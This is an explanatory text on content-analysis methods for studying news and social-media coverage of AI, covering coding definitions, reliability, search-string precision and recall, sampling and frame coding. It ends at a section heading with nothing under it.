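# Content Analysis of Media Coverage of Emerging Science: Coding Schemes, Reliability and Automated Classification

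## What content analysis is and what makes emerging science hard to code

Content analysis is a research method for drawing conclusions from texts by sorting them into defined categories. Researchers collect newspaper articles, broadcasts, speeches or social media posts, write rules for assigning each one to a category, apply the rules and count the results. They can then test claims that would otherwise rest on impressions, such as the claim that coverage of artificial intelligence (AI) has grown more negative. AI is an example of emerging science, which is research whose findings, uses and dangers are still disputed while journalists are already writing about it.

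Content analysis is much older than its name. In 1743 the Swedish state church examined ninety hymns from unsanctioned sources, largely by counting words and phrases, to decide whether they were blasphemous. It found no significant difference from the approved hymns, according to Macnamara's *Content analysis*, which traces the method from there through the sociologist Max Weber's 1910 call for systematic study of newspapers to the analysis of Nazi propaganda during the Second World War. According to Franzosi's *Content Analysis*, the basic ingredients of the method were in place by 1952, when the American researcher Bernard Berelson published the first general textbook.

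### From manifest content to inference

Berelson defined content analysis as a technique for the "objective, systematic and quantitative description of the manifest content of communication". Manifest content is the words, phrases and pictures on the page, while latent content is what a text implies without stating. For example, the manifest subject of an article that discusses a health policy only in terms of its cost is money, but a reader may also infer from the absence of patients that the writer ranks economics above well-being. Berelson's definition excludes latent content. Its appeal is that two people who count the same words should get the same number.

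Klaus Krippendorff (1932–2022), a communication scholar at the University of Pennsylvania, wrote the textbook that displaced this view. He defined content analysis as a technique for making "replicable and valid inferences from texts" to "the contexts of their use", meaning the settings in which people write, read and act on the texts. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) still takes that wording as the goal when testing how well language models code text. Krippendorff's definition omits three of Berelson's words. He replaced "objective" with "replicable", which requires only that other people following the same procedure reach the same result. He dropped "manifest" because he saw no reason to exclude latent meanings. He dropped "quantitative" because, as he explained in *The Changing Landscape of Content Analysis* (2019), every content analysis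 starts as an act of reading, and numbers become important only when there is more text than one scholar can handle and several people have to work to a common standard.

The largest change is the word "inferences". Berelson treated description as the goal, while Krippendorff treats it as a step towards a conclusion about something outside the texts, such as what their writers were attending to or what their readers came across. In the preface to the second edition of *Content Analysis*, Krippendorff (2004) called the older habit of stopping at description a "shallow counting game".

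### Why the reader matters to the measurement

The new definition reflected the argument that a text's meaning depends partly on who reads it. The name "content analysis" suggests instead that a text contains its meaning. In an interview for Krippendorff and Pooley's *Oral History of Klaus Krippendorff* (2023), Krippendorff pointed out that a container cannot hold milk for one person and wine for another, whereas texts often mean different things to different readers. Macnamara gives an example from China, where journalists described the Volkswagen New Beetle as a "pretty lemon". Chinese readers associate lemons with health and fertility, so the phrase was praise, but many Western readers would have taken it to mean a badly made car. A coder therefore cannot tell from the words alone whether the coverage was favorable.

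Krippendorff concluded that meaning arises when someone reads a text in a particular setting. If he was right, an article contains no correct answer against which the researcher can check a code. The researcher can instead specify a reading in advance, by writing down what counts as favorable and from whose point of view, and then test whether other people who follow those instructions assign the same codes. Krippendorff thought it a serious mistake to treat one's own categories as self-evident, because an analyst who does so sees no need to ask whether others would have chosen them or to tell users of the findings what the criteria were.

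Some readings of a text are still better than others. Baden, Boxman-Shabtai and colleagues (2023), in *Meaning multiplicity and valid disagreement in textual measurement*, accept that meaning arises in reading, but observe that most texts communicate well enough for people to reach some consensus about them. Coders decide whether a meaning defined by the researcher is present. This differs from recovering what the author intended, since researchers often want to record things an author never considered or would deny. It also differs from predicting how audiences will react. Researchers consider the audience only later, when they draw conclusions about the context from the codes.

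### The steps of a study

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether news about AI became more focused on risk after OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. *Content Analysis Workflow* (Reiter, 2023) lists the components of such a study in Krippendorff's scheme: unitizing, sampling, coding, reducing, inferring and narrating. Not every study needs all of them, and in practice researchers go back and forth between them.

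The researcher first chooses the texts by selecting newspapers, setting a date range (say, two years on either side of the release) and deciding which articles are about AI. If a search returns more articles than people can read, the researcher draws a sample, ideally one that leads to the same conclusion as analyzing all the articles would.

Researchers then choose the unit, the piece of text that receives a code, such as the article, the paragraph or the sentence. This choice affects the results. For example, a twelve-paragraph story about hiring software might have one paragraph on discrimination. If the unit is the article and any mention of harm counts, coders label the whole story as a risk story. If the unit is the paragraph, they label only one of the twelve paragraphs that way. So "more focused on risk" may mean that more articles mention a danger or that articles discuss dangers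 at greater length, and the first can happen without the second.

Then the researcher writes the codebook, which defines each category and explains how to apply it. Nakamura and colleagues, borrowing terms from the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier, describe this as moving from a background concept to a systematized one. The background concept of risk is everything that people might mean by the word. A systematized version for this study could be "the article presents an actual or possible harm from AI as one of its main subjects." The codebook also has to specify how to code awkward cases, such as an article warning that shares in AI companies may fall. Krippendorff insisted that coding instructions spell out the domain to which a category applies, because a word's meaning changes with the domain; "color" means different things for a traffic light and a political party.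 The meaning of "risk" differs in much the same way between the business page and the science page.

Coders, the people who assign the categories, first code the same set of articles independently. The researcher then calculates a reliability coefficient, which measures how much the coders agree after correcting for chance. If agreement is poor, the researcher revises the codebook and repeats the test on new articles. The coders divide up the remaining material only once agreement is acceptable.

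Reducing turns the codes into a result. If coders found 120 risk articles among 600 before the release and 210 among 700 after it, the number of risk articles rose by 75 percent, while their share of AI coverage rose from 20 to 30 percent. The share is the relevant figure because the question was about focus.

The last substantial step, inference, depends on what Krippendorff called an analytical construct, a reasoned link between the coded texts and the part of social life being studied. A rise from 20 to 30 percent is fairly direct evidence of what editors chose to print. To infer what readers came across, the researcher would want to consider placement, length and circulation, which Macnamara lists among the variables that media analysts commonly record. To infer that the public became more afraid, the researcher would need evidence from outside the newspapers, such as surveys. Attributing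 the rise to ChatGPT requires ruling out other possible causes from those years. The final component, narrating, means presenting the result so that others can follow it and repeat the work, which they can hardly do without the codebook.

### Reliability and validity

Two standards apply to all these steps. Reliability is the extent to which independent coders using the same codebook produce the same data. Validity is how well the codes capture the intended concept. Coding can be highly reliable but have little validity.

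The simplest codebook for the AI question would have one rule: an article is a risk article if it contains the word "risk". Any two people or computers would apply this rule identically, but it would wrongly include an article on how banks use AI to assess credit risk. It would also miss an article about a chatbot that invented court cases if the reporter wrote "danger" or "problem" instead. These errors may not cancel out over time. Suppose that 30 of every 100 AI articles concerned harm both before and after ChatGPT, but reporters used the word "risk" in 12 of those 30 before and 24 after. The rule would count twice as many harm articles per 100 in the later period, although coverage of harm had not changed, and rerunning the count would reproduce the error.

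At the other extreme, the researcher could ask experienced readers whether each article conveys a sense of danger. They would notice irony, quotation and emphasis that a keyword rule misses, but each would draw the line in a different place. Nakamura and colleagues describe an inherent tension between mechanical rules, which are easy to replicate but usually lose something of the concept, and holistic judgment, which keeps more of the concept but depends more on the individual reader. A codebook is a compromise between the two, and any codebook that is both usable and valid retains some ambiguity.

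The standard view puts reliability first, because if coders using the same rules cannot agree, nobody knows which set of data to trust. Baden and colleagues accept the need for replication but argue that disagreement is not always an error, because some texts support more than one code. A text may give too little information, as when an article says that AI "will transform hiring" without making clear whether that is good news. It may give too much, as when a company's warning that its new system is too dangerous to release also advertises the system. Or the categories may overlap, so that a story about a faked video of a politician fits "misinformation" and "criminal misuse" equally well. Researchers who respond by narrowing the instructions until everyone agrees risk, in the paper's phrase, "buying reliability at the cost of validity".

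The argument is convincing only if such disagreements recur, since a single split could just as well be due to carelessness. There is some evidence that they do. Nakamura and colleagues had three doctoral students and thirteen language models code the same political texts, and the texts that divided the students also tended to divide the models. This makes it harder to blame the disagreement on one inattentive coder. It doesn't justify poor agreement in general, because vague rules also produce recurring splits, and researchers can fix those by rewriting the rules.

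The same two standards apply whether people or machines do the coding. In hand coding, trained readers apply the codebook to each unit, which is slow and limits the size of the study. In machine coding, a program assigns the categories by looking up words in a list, by learning from examples that people have already coded, or, with a large language model (LLM), by following written instructions much as a human coder would. Krippendorff complained in 2019 that computer aids often reduced complex texts to simple counting schemes. That criticism fits word lists well but fits recent LLMs much less well, since Nakamura and colleagues found that these models agree with trained human coders about as often as the humans agree with each other. The researcher still has to decide whether a category is worth measuring.

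### What emerging science adds to the difficulty

Emerging science has less stable terms than election news, where everyone knows what a candidate is and when the vote takes place. "Artificial intelligence" may refer to a spam filter, a chess program or a chatbot, and the labels for particular kinds of system come and go within a few years. A search that relies on one label will miss articles as reporters adopt another. A harder problem is deciding where a category starts. In the late 1960s, Krippendorff joined a team under George Gerbner, dean of his school, that the US Surgeon General had asked to measure violence on television. There was no clear definition of where violence began, and coders often disagreed about whether a scene contained any. Gerbner suspected the television industry of keeping scenes ambiguous to escape blame. Krippendorff thought he was right, but replied that anyone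 who wanted to study the ambiguity would have to describe it reliably too. The boundary of "risk" in AI news is similarly vague, and some of the people reporters quote have an interest in keeping it that way.

Coverage also follows events, such as a product launch, a failure or a political hearing, and newspapers may write very little about a new technology in between. In the months after ChatGPT's release, for example, reporters covered an open letter of March 2023 that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. A comparison of the years before and after the release therefore also includes articles about the letter, and a researcher who sampled the week it was published would find coverage focused on danger.

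The categories that most interest researchers are often rare. If one AI article in a hundred discusses whether AI could cause human extinction, a random sample of 500 articles will contain about five, too few to show a trend. A coder who never used the category would still be right about 99 articles in every 100, so a high rate of agreement is weak evidence that coders can recognize it. Larger collections include more of the rare cases, but Nakamura and colleagues note that new borderline cases also keep appearing as a collection grows.

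Finally, the subject changes while the study is under way. Macnamara cites the methodologist Kimberly Neuendorf's rule that researchers should settle all variables and coding rules before observation begins, so that they don't adjust categories to suit the results. A codebook written in 2020 might have covered facial recognition, self-driving cars and lost factory jobs. It would probably have had no category for students handing in essays written by a chatbot, and coders would have marked those articles "other". Adding a category halfway through means going back over everything already coded. The way coders apply an existing category may also change. Suppose they must mark speculative claims about what AI will be able to do. In 2020 the sentence "a computer could write a passable college essay" would have qualified, but by 2024 students were using chatbots to do this every week. Coders who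 gave the sentence a different code in 2024 would have been applying the rule correctly.

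## Choosing the articles and posts

Before coding starts, the researcher has to choose a set of texts to represent "media coverage of AI". Coders can't correct mistakes made at this stage, because they see only the texts the researcher gives them.

### Outlets and archives

The choice of outlets depends on whose coverage the study is about. *Search term validation in agricultural economics* (Völker, Hirschauer and colleagues, 2025) studied German reporting on animal welfare using high-circulation national newspapers and magazines, the leading tabloid and an agricultural trade magazine, so that the outlets ranged from left-liberal to right-leaning. The choice still matters in a large collection. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) covers 12,385 articles on AI risks from 105 news sites in six countries, but all the Indian coverage came from four sites. American sites supplied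 64.5 percent of the articles, so an average over the whole collection mostly describes the United States.

Most researchers get their articles from Factiva or Nexis Uni, commercial databases to which university libraries subscribe. Both are large but have gaps. *Evaluation of Six News Aggregator Databases* cites a 2020 study in which Gilbert and Watkins searched four major databases, including Factiva and Nexis Uni, for 47 news outlets that had always been online-only. Only 14 were in any of the four. A study of AI coverage that relies on these databases may therefore miss much of the technology press that never had a print edition.

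Access also changes from year to year. Tufts Libraries (2025) dropped Nexis Uni in June 2025 because Factiva already held its most-used content. Six months later Uppsala University replaced Factiva with Nexis Uni (Uppsala University Library, 2025), so anyone there who had built a study on Factiva could no longer rerun the search. Licenses limit downloads as well. Users at the University of British Columbia can download 100 articles a session from Factiva (UBC Library, 2025), so 48,000 articles would take 480 sessions. After some users downloaded more than 10,000 at a time, Factiva limited the university to one article at a time from October 23, 2025, and the library had the problem fixed by December 18. Permission to read an article may not include permission to process it with an LLM. Dow Jones (2026), which owns Factiva, announced that publishers had licensed more than 8,000 of its sources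 for use with generative AI, so researchers who plan to filter or code articles with an LLM need to check whether their outlets are among them.

Media Cloud is a free alternative that collects news from the open web. Bermejo, Bhargava and colleagues (2026), in *Media Cloud 2.0*, report that it holds more than 1.8 billion stories. Users can search the full text but cannot download it, for copyright reasons, and the system does not support searches in logographic languages. Paywalls, blocks and broken feeds leave gaps in the collection. The number of stories has also fallen since 2022, and Bermejo and colleagues aren't sure why. Because the fall begins in the year of ChatGPT's release, a count of AI articles would understate any growth in coverage. Media Cloud also reports matching stories as a percentage of everything the chosen outlets published, which is a better measure here if the missing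 stories were as likely to concern AI as the rest.

When an article has vanished from a newspaper's site, researchers have often turned to the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, which stores copies of web pages. Publishers are now blocking the archive's crawlers because they don't want AI companies to take their articles from it. heise online's *Fighting AI training* reports that Nieman Lab counted 382 news sites blocking the crawlers, over 50 percent more than in January 2026. The New York Times is among them, according to Techdirt's *News Publishers Are Now Blocking The Internet Archive*.

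### Precision and recall

To find the AI articles in an archive, the researcher writes a search string, a combination of words that an article must contain. The string's precision is the share of the articles it returns that are relevant, and its recall is the share of the relevant articles in the archive that it returns.

precision = relevant hits ÷ all hits

recall = relevant hits ÷ (relevant hits + relevant articles missed)

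If a search string returns 1,000 articles and 800 of them are about AI, its precision is 80 percent. If the archive holds another 200 articles about AI that the string missed, its recall is also 80 percent. Adding terms with OR usually raises recall and lowers precision, while requiring a second term with AND usually does the reverse.

Stryker and colleagues (2006), in *Validation of Database Search Terms for Content Analysis*, proposed these two tests for news research. Mahl and colleagues (2022), in *Noise Pollution*, reviewed 105 studies that had combined search terms with automated content analysis and found that only 12.4 percent reported any such measure. They also searched for online news articles from 2016 to 2020 with the string "climat* chang* OR global warm*". It returned 97,828 articles, but of the 500 they read, only 283 had climate change as their main topic. A revised string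 with a precision of 0.86 returned 45,532. Coverage rose and fell in much the same way in both sets, so either would have shown the general trend. But coverage peaked in January 2017 in the larger set and in June 2017 in the smaller one, so a researcher using the larger set to find the event behind the peak would have looked in the wrong month.

Researchers also need a small codebook to define which articles are relevant. Völker and colleagues began with six criteria for deciding whether an article was about animal welfare on farms. In their second round, three coders read the same 100 articles and marked 43, 48 and 64 of them as relevant. The coders agreed well enough to serve as a standard for testing the search string only after the researchers had settled on thirteen criteria.

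Precision is easy to estimate by reading a random sample of the hits. Recall is much harder to estimate because it depends on articles that the string did not return. In the earlier example, reading all 1,000 hits would show that 800 are relevant, but not whether the string missed 50 AI articles or 5,000. Recall would be 94 percent in the first case and 14 percent in the second.

Researchers can estimate how many relevant articles a search string missed by reading a sample of those it left out. *Evaluating approaches to identifying research supporting the United Nations Sustainable Development Goals* (2022) describes analysts who did this for searches of academic papers. They judged the relevance of about 50 publications that a query had not returned and corrected their recall figure accordingly. They were working with specialized journals, where a good part of the omitted material could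 be relevant. In a newspaper archive, nearly all of it is irrelevant, so a sample of feasible size gives only an imprecise estimate. Suppose that a search for articles about AI leaves out 100,000 articles, and a researcher reads 500 of them and finds two about AI. The best estimate is 400 missed articles, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 50 to about 1,440. If the search found 800 relevant articles, its recall could be anywhere from 36 to 94 percent.

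Researchers therefore tend to run a deliberately broad string first and treat its hits as if they were the whole archive. Völker and colleagues got 2,699 texts this way. Their final string caught 52 of the 61 relevant articles in one sample of these texts and 116 of 127 in another, a recall of 85 and 91 percent. These figures depend on the broad string, which required a German word for animal protection, so an article about cages that never used such a word could not count as missed. The final string also returned 4,399 texts from the archive, so at least 1,700 of them were outside the set the coders sampled from, and nobody checked their relevance. Mahl and colleagues' recall figure of 0.83 has a similar limit, because all 500 of their test articles came from the original climate string.

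A better check uses relevant articles that the researcher found without the string. *A practical guide to evaluating sensitivity of literature search strings* (2025) recommends this for literature reviews, where the full set of relevant studies is also unknown. For AI news, the researcher could read several complete issues of a newspaper, mark every article about AI and see how many the string returns. A specialist AI reporter's articles would be quicker to collect, but they probably use obvious AI terms more often than court reports or arts reviews do.

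LLMs can suggest search terms, with mixed results so far. Völker and colleagues had two researchers spend up to 15 minutes working on search strings with each of two chatbots. ChatGPT's string caught 29 of the 61 relevant articles and Gemini's caught 10, while a researcher's own two-word string caught 47. ChatGPT's string returned more than twice as many texts from the archive as the two-word one, so a large number of hits does not indicate good recall. The study used 2024 chatbots, and their strings were not tested and revised. Newer models have done better at adding terms to an existing query. *InfiniSearch* (2026) reports a recall of 69.6 percent for plain keywords on a standard set of retrieval questions, and every LLM-expanded version had higher recall. The loosely associated terms, used alone, returned millions of documents for an average of 228 relevant ones.

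Another option is semantic search, which ranks texts by how close their meaning is to the query, so they don't need to contain its exact words. In *The Effect of Document Selection on Query-focused Text Analysis*, Rangreji, Zhong and Field (2026) compared seven ways of selecting 1,000 documents from collections of biomedical papers and reviews of doctors. Methods that used meaning generally led to more relevant topics than keywords did, and random selection came last in most tests. Semantic search suits a study of what themes exist, but it is less suited to studying trends, because selecting the top 1,000 texts from each year hides changes in how much newspapers wrote about AI.

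### When the vocabulary changes

A search string that passes these tests in one year may fail them in another. Suppose that newspapers ran 100 articles about AI in 2019 and 100 in 2024, and that the string is "artificial intelligence" OR "AI". In 2019 many reporters wrote "machine learning", "facial recognition" or "algorithm" instead, and the string found 65 of the articles. By 2024 "AI" was the usual term, and the string found 95. The results would show 46 percent growth in coverage that had not grown. If most of the articles missed in 2019 were about police use of facial recognition, the early coverage would also look less concerned with harm than it was.

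Other search strings miss relevant articles. A string built in 2018 around "machine learning" and "deep learning" would miss most articles about "generative AI", and it could not have included "ChatGPT" because the name did not yet exist. Web searches provide some evidence that AI terms do not rise and fall together. *Coupled-NeuralHP* (2026) analyzed American Google searches for 20 of these terms from 2014 onwards and found that general interest in AI accounted for 58.8 percent of the variation, and a separate surge in generative AI for another 13.1 percent. The study covered searches rather than news articles, but reporters were adopting the same new words.

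A longer list of search terms improves recall but also lets in irrelevant articles. The list in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* has 40 entries, including "machine learning", "generative AI", "ChatGPT" and "Stable Diffusion", an image generator. It also has "virtual reality" and "weapons system", which need not involve AI, and it lacks Claude, Gemini and Copilot. Adding those would bring in unrelated articles, since Claude is also a first name and Gemini a star sign. Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, used a broad search string that included "big data", "bot" and "chatbot" and obtained 371,312 newspaper articles from 2018 to 2024. They remark that entrepreneurs and journalists use the term "AI" to draw attention to their work. If that habit has spread, the precision of "AI" as a search term has probably fallen while its recall has risen.

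Researchers can deal with much of this by estimating precision and recall separately for each period. It also helps to report the trend with both the original search string and one that adds new terms. A rise that appears with only one string may reflect a change in vocabulary.

### Duplicates and wire copy

Archives often hold the same article several times, as a print version, a web version and a later update. Newspapers also print stories from news agencies such as the Associated Press, so one agency report on an AI company can appear in forty of them. Mahl and colleagues removed duplicates by deleting articles whose first 50 words were identical. This is quick, but it misses copies of an agency story if a local editor has rewritten the opening.

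Whether to delete repeated wire stories depends on the research question. Forty printings of one report reflect a single reporter's decision, so a study of how journalists write about AI can count them once. But if the study is about what readers came across, removing 39 of them would understate the report's reach. Some wire stories may already be missing from the archive, because a newspaper that prints an agency's story does not necessarily have the right to license it to a database.

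### Sampling over time

When people do the coding, there are usually too many articles left to code, and researchers have traditionally reduced the number by sampling a constructed week. This consists of one Monday picked at random from all the Mondays in the period, one Tuesday from all the Tuesdays, and so on. Newspapers print more news on days when they sell more advertising, such as Wednesdays and Sundays, so a random draw of dates may include too many large issues, and seven days in a row may fall in an unusual week. Riffe, Aust and Lacy (1993) compared the three methods and found that a single constructed week represented six months of a newspaper more efficiently than the others. *The Efficiency of Constructed Week Sampling for Content Analysis of Online News* (Hester and Dougall, 2007) found that online news needs two to five constructed weeks for the same period.

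These rules come from studies of everything an outlet publishes. Coverage of one subject is much less even, especially when it follows events, as AI coverage does. Suppose a newspaper runs 1,000 AI articles in 26 weeks, 300 of them in the week after a major release. It then runs about 43 articles a day in that week and 4 a day in the others. A single constructed week has a 76 percent chance of containing no day from the busy week, in which case the researcher finds 28 articles and estimates a total of 728. If it contains one such day, the estimate rises to about 1,740. Almost no sample gives an estimate close to the true total of 1,000.

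Parkin and Green (2016), in *Terrorism in the News*, measured the problem for terrorism coverage, which also follows events. They collected all 1,097 articles that a search for "terrorism" and "terrorist" returned from the 1990 New York Times, then tested which kinds of sample best matched the full set. Constructed weeks were still the best method, but it took 20 to 29 of them to represent the year, or 140 to 203 days out of 365, which saves little work. The researchers could not have used a list of attacks to choose the days, because the amount of coverage was only weakly related to the number of incidents. This was one newspaper in one year, and AI coverage may be more or less uneven, but the old rule of one constructed week per half-year looks unsafe for AI coverage. Since a database search already produces a list of hits, the researcher can instead draw articles at random within each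 month and weight the months by their number of hits when combining them.

### How Piper and Pearman built their corpus

Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, compared AI news in North America, China, India and the Middle East and found North American coverage the most cautionary. They searched Factiva for "Artificial Intelligence" OR "AI" in 12 English-language newspapers and broadcasters from January 1, 2022 to September 9, 2024, and obtained 48,201 articles. Many mentioned AI without being about it, and some were about Air India, whose airline code is AI.

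To remove these, Piper and Pearman tried four filters, all using OpenAI's GPT-4o. One checked whether AI was the article's "main character" or the object of opinions in it, another looked for AI in the first five sentences, and a third counted mentions. The fourth, which they chose, had the model name the article's three central topics and kept the article if AI was among them. It kept 8,924 articles, fewer than one in five.

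That choice rested on 100 hand-labeled articles, on which the filter reached a weighted F1 of 0.85. F1 combines precision and recall, and the weighted version averages the scores for the "about AI" and "not about AI" groups according to their size. A large, easy group of irrelevant articles can therefore hide mistakes in the small group that matters. For example, if 20 of the 100 articles were about AI, a filter that found 12 of them and wrongly kept 7 others would score 0.85. Piper and Pearman don't report precision and recall separately, so readers can't rule this out. They also picked the best of four filters on the same 100 articles that supplied the score, which tends to inflate the winner's score. Völker and colleagues guarded against this by testing their final string on 200 new articles.

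Piper and Pearman also needed articles that were not about AI, to find out whether North American news is more negative in general. They drew 1,000 per region from the articles that the filter had rejected, sensibly reasoning that these resemble the AI articles in section, length and industry. But the rejected articles also include AI articles that the filter missed. At the rate in the example above, 8 in 81, about 400 of the 4,000 comparison articles would be about AI, which would make the two groups look more alike than they are. The rest are not ordinary news either, because they all contain "AI" in some sense. False hits like Air India are presumably most common in the Indian papers, so the comparison group would differ from region to region.

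The abstract describes the result as "12,924 English-language news articles about AI". Nearly a third of these, 4,000 articles, failed the filter, meaning that Piper and Pearman classed them as not about AI. The correct figure for the size of the AI corpus is the 8,924 articles that passed.

The regional samples are also narrower than their names suggest. The Times of India supplied 1,766 of the 3,167 Indian articles on AI, and the two newspapers representing China, the South China Morning Post and China Daily, publish in English and have many readers abroad. Piper and Pearman found that their main regional difference remained when any one newspaper was left out. They did not estimate the recall of the search itself, which missed any article about ChatGPT or facial recognition that used neither search term.

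### Posts on social media

Studies of social media face the same questions with less access to data. Bermejo and colleagues write that it is no longer possible to pull rich data from Facebook or X, and researchers now use whatever data they can get. Anthis and colleagues limited their X posts to verified accounts, partly because the platform restricts its data interface and partly to avoid low-quality posts. This probably removed a good deal of spam, but it also changed whose opinions they were studying. Twitter used to give its verification badge to accounts it considered notable, but since 2023 X has mainly sold it to subscribers. In a study that runs from 2018 to 2024, "verified" therefore refers to different groups of people at the beginning and the end, unless the researcher fixes a list of accounts in advance.

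Posts also disappear when users delete them or platforms suspend the accounts, so a researcher who collects posts from March 2023 three years later will miss some. The missing posts are unlikely to be a random selection, since people delete predictions that turned out wrong and platforms remove abuse. A late collection may therefore look calmer than the original discussion. Web archives are becoming less helpful, since Reddit now blocks the Internet Archive's main crawler, according to WIRED's *The Internet's Most Powerful Archiving Tool Is in Peril* (2026). The only real protection is to collect posts as they appear and record the collection date.

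Search strings work badly on short texts. A reply such as "this is terrifying" under a video of a robot contains no AI term, so the string misses it, and a coder who saw the reply without the video could not tell what was terrifying. Collecting whole threads solves part of the problem but brings in many replies about something else. Words are also used differently in different media. In a newspaper "bot" usually means software, while in an argument on X it is often an insult, so Anthis and colleagues' string would return quarrels that have nothing to do with AI.

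Some accounts are bots, and people now write many texts with the help of LLMs. The clearest measurements of AI-written text come from news. *Echoes of Automation* (2025) ran three detection programs on more than 40,000 news articles from 2020 to 2024 and found more machine-written text after ChatGPT's release, with the largest shift at local outlets. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) followed ten experienced reporters, whose use of AI rose from 0 percent before ChatGPT to 40 percent in 2025. These figures don't apply to reporters in general, because the study picked only people with at least three articles that its detector had already flagged. Posts are harder to judge than articles because a detector has only a sentence or two to work with.

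How much machine-written posts matter again depends on the research question. They count like any other post in a study of what users saw, but may not count at all in a study of what people think about AI. One person with an LLM can produce hundreds of posts in different words, which a search for duplicates won't catch. A partial check is to repeat the analysis with only one post per account. If the trend disappears, a few prolific accounts produced it, but this check would miss someone who runs hundreds of accounts.

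## Writing the coding scheme

After collecting the articles, the researcher writes the codebook, which lists the variables (the properties of a text that coders record) and the categories each variable can take. The researcher also has to choose the unit to code and decide whether the categories have an order and whether one text can fall into several of them.

### Units and variables

Researchers who study frames usually code whole articles. Matthes and Kohring (2008), in *The Content Analysis of Media Frames*, suggest that they do so because an article is easy to define. Van Enschot, Spooren and colleagues (2024) point out in *Taming our wild data* that coders who divide up a text themselves may disagree about how many units it contains and where each one starts. But codes for a whole article don't record who said what. If an article quotes an executive who expects AI to cure diseases and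 a union official who expects it to eliminate jobs, its codes would include "health benefit" and "job losses" but wouldn't show which speaker expected which. A researcher who wants to know which groups promote which views has to code each speaker's statements separately.

A study of AI coverage might record six variables: topic, source, tone, risk, benefit and frame. Topic is the subject matter, such as medicine or regulation. Source is a person or organization whose views the article reports. In *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence*, Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker (2025) distinguish actors who speak for themselves in an article from those whom others merely discuss. When they used a program to count names in AI news, it overestimated the role of politicians because many of the politicians named weren't speaking. To keep human coders from making the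 same mistake, a codebook can limit sources to people and organizations that the article quotes or paraphrases.

A tone variable needs a specified target, because an article may be positive about an AI company's profits and negative about its chatbot. Without one, coders who mark "positive" or "negative" may be judging different things. One article can also praise and criticize the same target. Matthes and Kohring analyzed New York Times articles on biotechnology for which coders had recorded positive and negative judgments as separate variables. In one group of 67 articles about the benefits of research, all contained a positive judgment and 52 percent also contained a negative one. A single tone variable would have hidden the criticism or classed those articles as neutral.

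Risks and benefits need separate variables, because otherwise a researcher cannot tell an article that weighs dangers against advantages from one that mentions neither. Chuan, Tsai and Cho (2019) recorded both, alongside topics and frames, in *Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers*.

Each variable also has a level of measurement, which determines what arithmetic makes sense. Topic is nominal because categories such as medicine and regulation have no order. Tone is ordinal because positive ranks above neutral and neutral above negative, but the two steps may not be the same size. Researchers often score tone as 1, 0 and −1 anyway and report the average. If all 100 articles were neutral in one year, and 50 were positive and 50 negative in another, the average would be zero in both years. Reporting the share of articles in each category would show the change.

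Finally, the researcher decides whether coders assign each article to one category or mark every category as present or absent. Assigning one category suits questions about what an article is mainly about, but it can create false trends. Suppose that 40 of 100 AI articles in 2022 discuss job losses and no other danger. In 2023, 40 of 100 again discuss job losses, but 30 of these open with a warning about human extinction. If coders may record only the main risk and choose extinction for those 30, the number of job-loss articles appears to fall from 40 to 10. With present-or-absent codes, job losses stay at 40 and extinction rises from 0 to 30. However, coders must then make a decision about every category in every article.

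### What a frame is

The frame is the hardest of the six variables to code. Most researchers start from the definition in *Framing* (Entman, 1993), which says that to frame is to select some aspects of a situation and make them more prominent in a text, so as to promote a particular view of what the problem is, what causes it, how to judge it morally or what to do about it. Entman's example is American foreign news during the Cold War, which presented certain civil wars as problems, blamed communist rebels, condemned their "atheistic aggression" and recommended American support for the other side.

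The four elements help separate frames from topics. Suppose two newspapers cover a hiring program that rejects most of the women who apply. One describes the problem as discrimination, blames the company for not testing the program, calls the result unfair and recommends compulsory audits. The other describes the problem as a threat to a promising tool, blames the old records the program learned from, calls the outcry excessive and recommends better data. Both articles cover the same topic but frame it differently. Graves-Sandriman (2026), in *A Model of Frame Categories for Analyzing Media Discourse of Emerging Technologies*, notes that some studies of technology news claim to identify frames but report a list of topics.

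Entman also wrote that a text need not contain all four elements, so the codebook has to set how many an article needs to count as having a frame. If coders must find all four, most short news reports will have no frame. If one is enough, any article that mentions a danger has a frame, and the variable adds nothing to a simple risk code. Readers can't compare two studies without knowing how many elements each one required.

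A message's prominence also affects its influence. Entman complained that coders often "simply tote up" positive and negative messages, as if all had the same influence. An article headlined "AI threatens elections" may have two alarming sentences at the top and four reassuring ones near the end. Counting sentences would classify it as favorable, although most readers would probably take away the alarming message. Codebooks can account for prominence by giving the headline and opening paragraphs their own codes.

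Psychologists sometimes use "framing" more narrowly, to mean expressing the same facts in different words, which is called equivalence framing. Entman describes an experiment in which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose a response to a disease expected to kill 600. When they described one program as saving 200 people, 72 percent chose it. When they described the same outcome as 400 deaths, 22 percent did. News stories about AI more often emphasize different facts, such as cures in one story and layoffs in another, so content analysis of AI news deals mainly with emphasis. Some scholars want to restrict the term to equivalence framing, but *Computational frame analysis revisited* (Kunjar, Smith and colleagues, 2025) argues that this would leave out much of what journalists do.

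### Generic and issue-specific frames

Researchers can take frames from earlier work or develop them from the articles they are studying. Generic frames apply to many subjects, while issue-specific frames apply to only one. Researchers usually cite de Vreese's *News framing* for this distinction. A well-known generic set comes from Holli Semetko and Patti Valkenburg, who in 2000 coded political news for conflict, human interest, economic consequences, morality and responsibility. For AI, *Contending Frames*, from CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, used the issue-specific frames "Competition", "Killer Robots" and "World Without Work".

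Generic frames allow comparison between subjects but may miss what is distinctive about one of them. Kunjar and colleagues, who studied news about the 2022 mpox epidemic, developed their own list because they kept finding frames that the generic ones did not cover. However, a scheme that fits mpox closely can't be used to test whether reporters treated AI differently. Some researchers combine the two approaches. Kaur and Arora (2025), in *Beyond the Battlefield*, applied a standard generic list with headings such as "Economic" and "Health and safety" to news about the war in Gaza, then added indicators that distinguish reporting focused on fighting from reporting focused on peace. The generic headings alone would have shown which aspects of the war reporters covered, but little about how they interpreted it.

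### The problem of coder frames

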